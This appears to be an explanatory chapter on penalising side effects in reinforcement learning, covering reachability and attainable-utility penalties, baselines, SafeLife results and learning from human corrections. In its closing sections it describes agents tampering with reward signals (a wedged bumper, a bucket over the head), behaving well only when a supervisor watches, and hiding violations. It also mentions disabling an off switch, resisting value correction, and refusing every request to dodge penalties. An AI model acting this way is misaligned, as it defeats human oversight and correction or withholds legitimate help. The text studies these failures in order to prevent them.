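In all the designs so far, somebody decided in advance which event was harmful, and a bumper, a simulator or a judge detected it. A harm missing from the reward carries no penalty. Suppose a vase stands between the robot and its dock, and is too light to close the bumper switch. The straight route takes 10 steps and knocks the vase over, while the way round takes 12. If each step subtracts 1 from the reward and reaching the dock adds 50, the total is 40 for breaking the vase and 38 for sparing it. Breaking the vase would still give the higher total if it saved only one step.

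Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small test worlds around this gap. The agent receives a reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wants. In one world, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out again. The hidden score subtracts 10 for that, but the reward subtracts nothing, and both learning programs they tested ignored whether they could move the box back. More training can help an agent that keeps falling into lava, because it earns more reward by improving, but it would not have helped here, because the reward gave the agent no incentive to keep the box out of the corner.

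Software agents cause similar damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked for actions the user had not authorised, such as contacting the wrong person. The models took unauthorised actions in 15.2% of runs, and in 38.8% of runs where the request was ambiguous. Among models that reached the goal about equally often, some took unauthorised actions up to 4.7 times as often as others.

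### Penalising change in general

Nobody can list every vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed penalising the agent for closing off possibilities, whatever they are. The penalty is

β × (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

where s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the baseline, meaning the state it would be in otherwise, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets the size of the penalty. The formula without β is called relative reachability.

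Suppose the room with the vase has 40 states, 20 with the vase whole and 20 with it broken, and let R be 1 if the robot can reach a state and 0 if it can't. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 40 states. Once it breaks, the robot can reach only the 20 with the vase broken, so the average loss is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5β. The detour reduces the reward by 2, so any β above 4 makes breaking the vase worse than taking the detour, even though the formula has no term for vases.

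Some tasks, such as the paper's example of making an omelette, require irreversible changes. Suppose that breaking the eggs also closes off half the states and that the omelette earns a reward of 50. The agent will then make it as long as β is below 100, so a β of 10 would protect the vase and still allow the omelette. The formula treats the vase and the eggs alike, and the outcomes differ only because the task gives different rewards for breaking them.

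The penalty also grows slowly as damage accumulates if the measure gives every state equal weight. In a room with many vases, breaking the first closes off half of all states, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, but someone would then have to specify those states.

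In 2019, Alexander Turner and two colleagues introduced attainable utility preservation, which is based on goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The agent estimates how much reward it could get under each, and receives a penalty for any action that changes those amounts compared with doing nothing. If one auxiliary function gives a reward of 10 for putting the vase on a shelf, breaking the vase adds 10 to the total change, even though nobody wants the vase on a shelf. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, treats both measures as versions of one formula, a weighted sum of changes in value. They differ mainly in which values enter the sum and whether gains count as well as losses.

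A designer must choose whether to penalise gains as well as losses. In a test world where the agent could disable its own off switch, some agents penalised only for losses did so, while agents penalised for any change did not. But penalising gains also discourages useful changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only negative changes.

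### Compared with what?

The baseline can cause more trouble than the measure. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it is penalized for changes that other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a hungry customer waits at the end of a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant. An agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt, because it would be penalized for the irreversible change if the customer ate the sushi.

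A baseline in which the agent never acts avoids that problem but creates another. In a second world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent then receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change. To catch delayed damage, the program also works out what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. This baseline fails when doing nothing would cause a disaster. A car on a winding road crashes if nobody steers, so spilling coffee over the seats looks harmless by comparison.

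With the one-step baseline, both measures performed nearly perfectly in the sushi, vase and box worlds. In the box world, agents without a penalty scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal. But in the sushi world, a badly designed penalty was worse than none. Agents there scored 0.8 without a penalty and 0 with a penalty that used the starting-state baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues also chose β by trying eight values, from 0.1 to 300, and keeping the one with the best hidden score. A designer has no such score for harms that nobody has listed.

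### SafeLife

A more demanding test is *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for building patterns, removing them or reaching an exit. The grid also contains green patterns that don't affect the reward. Many are so fragile that the agent can destroy them or make them spread chaotically just by walking past. Agents trained on the reward alone did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

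*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal to apply attainable utility preservation to the game. The goal came from a network that had learned to compress images of the game into one number during 100,000 random steps. In the most chaotic task, the agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without the penalty. In the other three tasks, it caused roughly 28%, 63% and 75% of the side effects, and in one of these it earned less reward.

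Surprisingly, a single arbitrary goal works. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying things reduces how well an agent could achieve most goals, and that almost any goal can therefore be used to detect the damage. They tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained them in, so the results don't show how well the caution carries over to new ones. When they raised the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

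Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports the effects of varying the coefficient of a side-effect penalty over a wide range in three SafeLife tasks. In pattern creation, agents could earn a fairly high reward or cause few side effects, but none did both. Every agent had a negative overall score, so doing nothing would have been better.

Pattern removal was easier, and most agents did well. The exact value of the coefficient hardly mattered as long as it was small. Performance collapsed near 0.35, and at slightly higher values side effects fell almost to zero because the agents had stopped doing the task. Between those points both performance and safety were poor, so no coefficient improved safety while preserving performance.

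In the navigation task, the agent only had to reach an exit. One region contained fragile green patterns and another contained yellow patterns that regrew after any disturbance, so a careful agent would have walked through the yellow ones. Larger penalties reduced the damage somewhat, but agents did not reliably learn to avoid the green patterns at any penalty coefficient, and a larger penalty doesn't help an agent that has not learned which patterns are fragile.

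Turner and colleagues' better result suggests that what the penalty measures matters more than its size. The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Newer side-effect penalties

*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) teaches an agent skills that each change particular variables, such as the position of one object, and penalises changes to all the others. The designer still has to divide the world into variables, but doesn't have to say which changes are harmful. Dividing each variable's weight by its range keeps a variable that runs from 0 to 1,000 from outweighing one that runs from 0 to 1.

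*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) estimates reversibility from experience. For each action, the program records the share of times the agent returns to its earlier state within a set number of steps, and the penalty is λ × (1 − that share). Because only actual returns count, an action the agent could have undone but didn't is treated as irreversible. An agent heading straight for its goal never turns back, so its progress looks irreversible too.

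Their program also has an undo function that returns the agent to where it was when an action turns out much worse than expected. In the cliff-walking task, where Q-learning and SARSA behave differently, the whole method cut falls by more than 99.8%, but tests with parts removed showed that the undo function was the critical component. The result is therefore weak evidence that the penalty works, and an undo function can't repair physical damage such as a broken vase.

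*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language models. Several smaller models score each possible action, and the penalty grows with the difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious fallback. The weight on the penalty adjusts automatically, through the same kind of update used to keep a model within a cost limit. Here the update aims for a target rate of violations instead, and it happens while the model is in use rather than during training.

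They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can lie, steal and betray people to get ahead. These are the averages over ten runs of one game:

| Method | Steps with avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious fallback | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

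At the loosest target, violations fell by about 40% with no loss of reward, but stricter targets lowered the reward. The penalty doesn't require a list of harms, but the adjustment does, because something has to recognise each violation after it happens. Here a model checked for the 13 kinds of violation that the game's makers had defined. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

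### Learning danger from examples and corrections

People can often recognise a harm they could not have listed in advance, so a designer can show the agent examples. Intrinsic fear learns from the agent's own catastrophes. In *Fear based Intrinsic Reward as a Barrier Function for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Sanchez, Sahin and Heard (2024) instead trained a network beforehand on pictures of situations to avoid. The more the agent's view resembles these pictures, the larger its penalty, so the penalty begins before the agent reaches the danger.

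The example pictures came from an empty room in a simple grid game, and the agents then learned in other grid worlds. In a world with moving obstacles, agents learned avoidance with networks that had classified 68 to 95% of the examples correctly, but not with one that had classified all of them correctly. Sanchez and colleagues think that network had learned details peculiar to the first room. In a less similar world with lava, a network with 72% accuracy worked, but networks with 80% and 100% failed. With so few runs, some of this may be chance. Accuracy on the examples didn't show which network would work elsewhere, so a designer would have to run the agent in the new world to find out.

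In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), an agent in unfamiliar surroundings can ask a human "parent" before it acts. It offers two possible actions, and the parent picks one or rejects both. The chance of asking is p raised to the number of times the agent has already asked in similar surroundings. If p is 0.5, the agent always asks the first time, but the chance falls to a half after it has asked once and a quarter after it has asked twice. Later, the parent also compares recordings of the agent's behaviour. The agent learns to predict which action the parent would prefer, and does not use reward.

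They tried this in a world where stepping into water destroys the agent, and trained each version 1,000 times. An ordinary reinforcement learner died about 2,300 times on average before it learned the best route. An agent that learned only from comparisons of recordings died 47 times. Asking for guidance with p at 0.5 reduced that to 15 deaths. Setting p at 0.99 reduced it to 0.6 but took about 49 questions. The parent in these tests was a program that knew the dangers and never made a mistake, whereas a real person would tire and miss some dangers.

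Frye and Feige also explain why they did not turn the parent's choices into a reward. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which of two equally long recordings scores higher, so the parent's choices between such recordings cannot determine that constant. But the constant matters when routes differ in length. Suppose reaching the goal adds 1 to the score and an irreversible side effect subtracts 1. In the box world, the harmful route takes five steps and scores 0, and the safe route takes seven and scores 1. If the learned reward is 1 lower at every step, the scores become −5 and −6, and the harmful route scores higher.

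Corrections also give the agent little information about what to do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows that many policies can lead to equally few interventions, so which one the agent learns depends on what else the training method favours. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty without any reward for the task ended every run with a success rate of zero. Similarly, a language model can avoid every penalty for harm by refusing every request. The paper recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for doing the right thing.

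### Prices and prohibitions

An agent facing a finite penalty will still take the penalized action if the reward is large enough. Suppose a delivery robot receives a penalty of 100 for entering a nursery while a child is asleep. It will stay out if the reward for the parcel inside is 60 and go in if the reward is 150. Someone who later raises the reward for deliveries also changes when the robot will enter the nursery, perhaps without knowing that the penalty exists.

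A prohibition removes the action from the robot's options, so the robot won't take it however valuable the parcel is. The large penalties that Massiani and colleagues studied have the same effect on a perfect agent, but only until the rewards grow large enough to outweigh them. A limit on average harm falls in between, because the agent can still trade harm for reward below the limit.

Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid. But constraints are too rigid as a general rule against side effects, because an agent that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette. Penalties are therefore better for harms that a good enough reason can justify, such as scratching a table leg. Bans work for harms that no task could justify, but only if someone has thought of those harms in advance.

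A larger penalty may not even change the behaviour. In *TAP* (2026), agents could check whether an action was safe before taking it. When the penalties were multiplied by 4 or 8, most risky episodes still ended in a violation, and the agents still rarely checked. The agents were trained with GRPO, whose rescaling largely cancels an increase in the penalty, as it did with harmful answers from language models. In groups of attempts where nothing went wrong, agents that checked scored slightly worse than those that didn't, so training discouraged checking.

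To enforce a ban, engineers commonly put a safeguard between the agent and its motors that replaces any forbidden action with a permitted one. The agent can then learn too little from its mistakes. If the limit is 1 metre per second, the safeguard changes commands of 2 and 5 to 1, and the results look identical. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to add a penalty whenever the safeguard changes an action, often the square of the distance between the original action and its replacement. The penalty for a command of 5 would then be 16 times the penalty for a command of 2. The penalty teaches the agent to stop choosing forbidden actions, while the safeguard blocks any it still chooses.

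*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves a guarantee for such a safeguard, a gate that allows only the actions that minimize the worst possible future harm. Harm then never exceeds the level guaranteed at the start, whatever reward the agent pursues and however much it continues to learn. A learned gate still works if its errors are below 0.1, because the model grades harm as 0, 0.8 or 1, and errors that small cannot reverse the order of two grades at least 0.2 apart. The theorem holds only for the worlds the designer has described and the harms the gate can grade, so a gate with no grade for broken vases will let the robot break them.

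### When the signal parts from the harm

Even when a harm is listed, the agent can avoid the penalty without avoiding the harm. If the robot wedges its bumper so that the switch no longer closes, the penalties stop, and the agent values this as highly as being in an empty room. Similarly, some of the people who wore Paul Brand's shock-giving gloves and socks stopped the shocks by turning the device off.

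One of Leike and colleagues' worlds rewards an agent for every tomato plant that looks watered. It also contains a bucket that makes all the plants look watered when the agent puts it over its head. Both learning programs used the bucket. One remedy is to let the agent learn about rewards from several sources, so that it can ignore a corrupted one. For example, if the robot's motors strain against something while its bumper registers nothing, the program could ignore the bumper.

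Harm can also go unpunished because nobody is watching. In another of the test worlds, taking a shortcut brings a penalty of 30 if a supervisor is present and no penalty otherwise. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. Both programs learned to take the long way when watched and the shortcut when alone, which is the best policy for the reward they received. If they had been unable to see whether the supervisor was present, the shortcut would have brought an average penalty of 15, which far outweighs the few steps it saves. Leike and colleagues therefore mention random inspections as one possible remedy.

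Matters get worse if the agent can influence whether anyone notices. Suppose breaking a rule gains 10, and a supervisor detects half of all open violations. For an effort of 2, the agent can hide a violation so that the chance of detection falls to 5%. With a penalty of P, the options are worth

open violation: 10 − 0.5P

hidden violation: 8 − 0.05P

obeying the rule: 0

With a penalty of 4, the agent breaks the rule openly. With any penalty between about 4.4 and 160, its best option is to break the rule and hide it. Raising the penalty from 4 to 100 therefore cuts detected violations by 90%, even though the agent breaks the rule as often as before. Better detection is a more reliable fix than a larger penalty. If the supervisor caught 40% of hidden violations, any penalty above 20 would make obeying the rule the agent's best option.

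Leaving unobserved acts out of training also helps. An ordinary learner records an unseen violation as unpenalised. Frye and Feige's agent gets no feedback when the supervisor is absent, so it doesn't learn that the shortcut then goes unpunished. They trained it 100 times with the supervisor present, and it never took the shortcut after the supervisor left, though in four of the trials the changed surroundings confused it and it ran into a wall. For language models, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares penalising the outputs that a monitor flags with excluding them from the main training signal.

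### Too much correction and too little

These failures suggest that a designer might want to stop correcting an agent at some point. The longer rewards and penalties shape what an agent values, the more closely those values fit the signal, including its faults. A robot that has learned to avoid collisions but has never tried wedging its bumper behaves better than one that trains until it discovers that wedging the bumper prevents the penalty. The designer could freeze the first robot's values while letting it keep learning about its surroundings.

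Too little correction is also dangerous, because the frozen values depend on what the agent happened to meet first but must apply in situations that never came up in training. A robot whose values are frozen too early will avoid curtains forever. The risk is greater with broad aims such as human flourishing, which combine many things that usually occur together. When a new situation includes some of these things without the others, people can consider how they feel about it and adjust. An agent with frozen values can't do this, and could settle on an interpretation of the aim that its designers would find absurd.

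Stopping early helps only if the agent has already learned the right lesson, which it may not have. An agent is penalized when it is caught, so "avoid being caught" may be easier to learn than "avoid doing harm". An agent could also take the decision away from its designer by avoiding experiences that would change its values, as some people never try a cigarette because they don't want to start liking them. This is desirable if the agent's values are good, but it also protects bad values from correction.

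A more promising idea is to suspend the updates only when the signal is unreliable. Human compassion may work partly this way. People learn it around others, whose reactions correct them, and mostly do not unlearn it when they are alone and could be selfish without consequences. But suspending updates can also preserve a mistake. For example, someone with a phobia may see thousands of harmless spiders and remain just as afraid.

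One reply to the worry about new situations is that language models already apply human moral judgements sensibly to cases they have never met. Critics of this reply say that few of these cases are truly new to the models, because the training text is full of people's reactions to invented worlds. They add that the models learned this ability mainly by imitating people, and that imitation may matter less as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training. The reply also addresses only judgement, and a model that judges a case well may still not act accordingly.

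Another reply is that people are not very good at recognizing unlisted harms either. For most of history, few people objected to slavery, and argument and cultural change did more than instinct to persuade them. A machine that learns from the written record of those arguments might extend its values to new cases better than a person relying on instinct. However, an ancient Egyptian would probably find much of today's morality wrong, and there is no agreed way to tell whether values that change in a new situation have improved or merely drifted.
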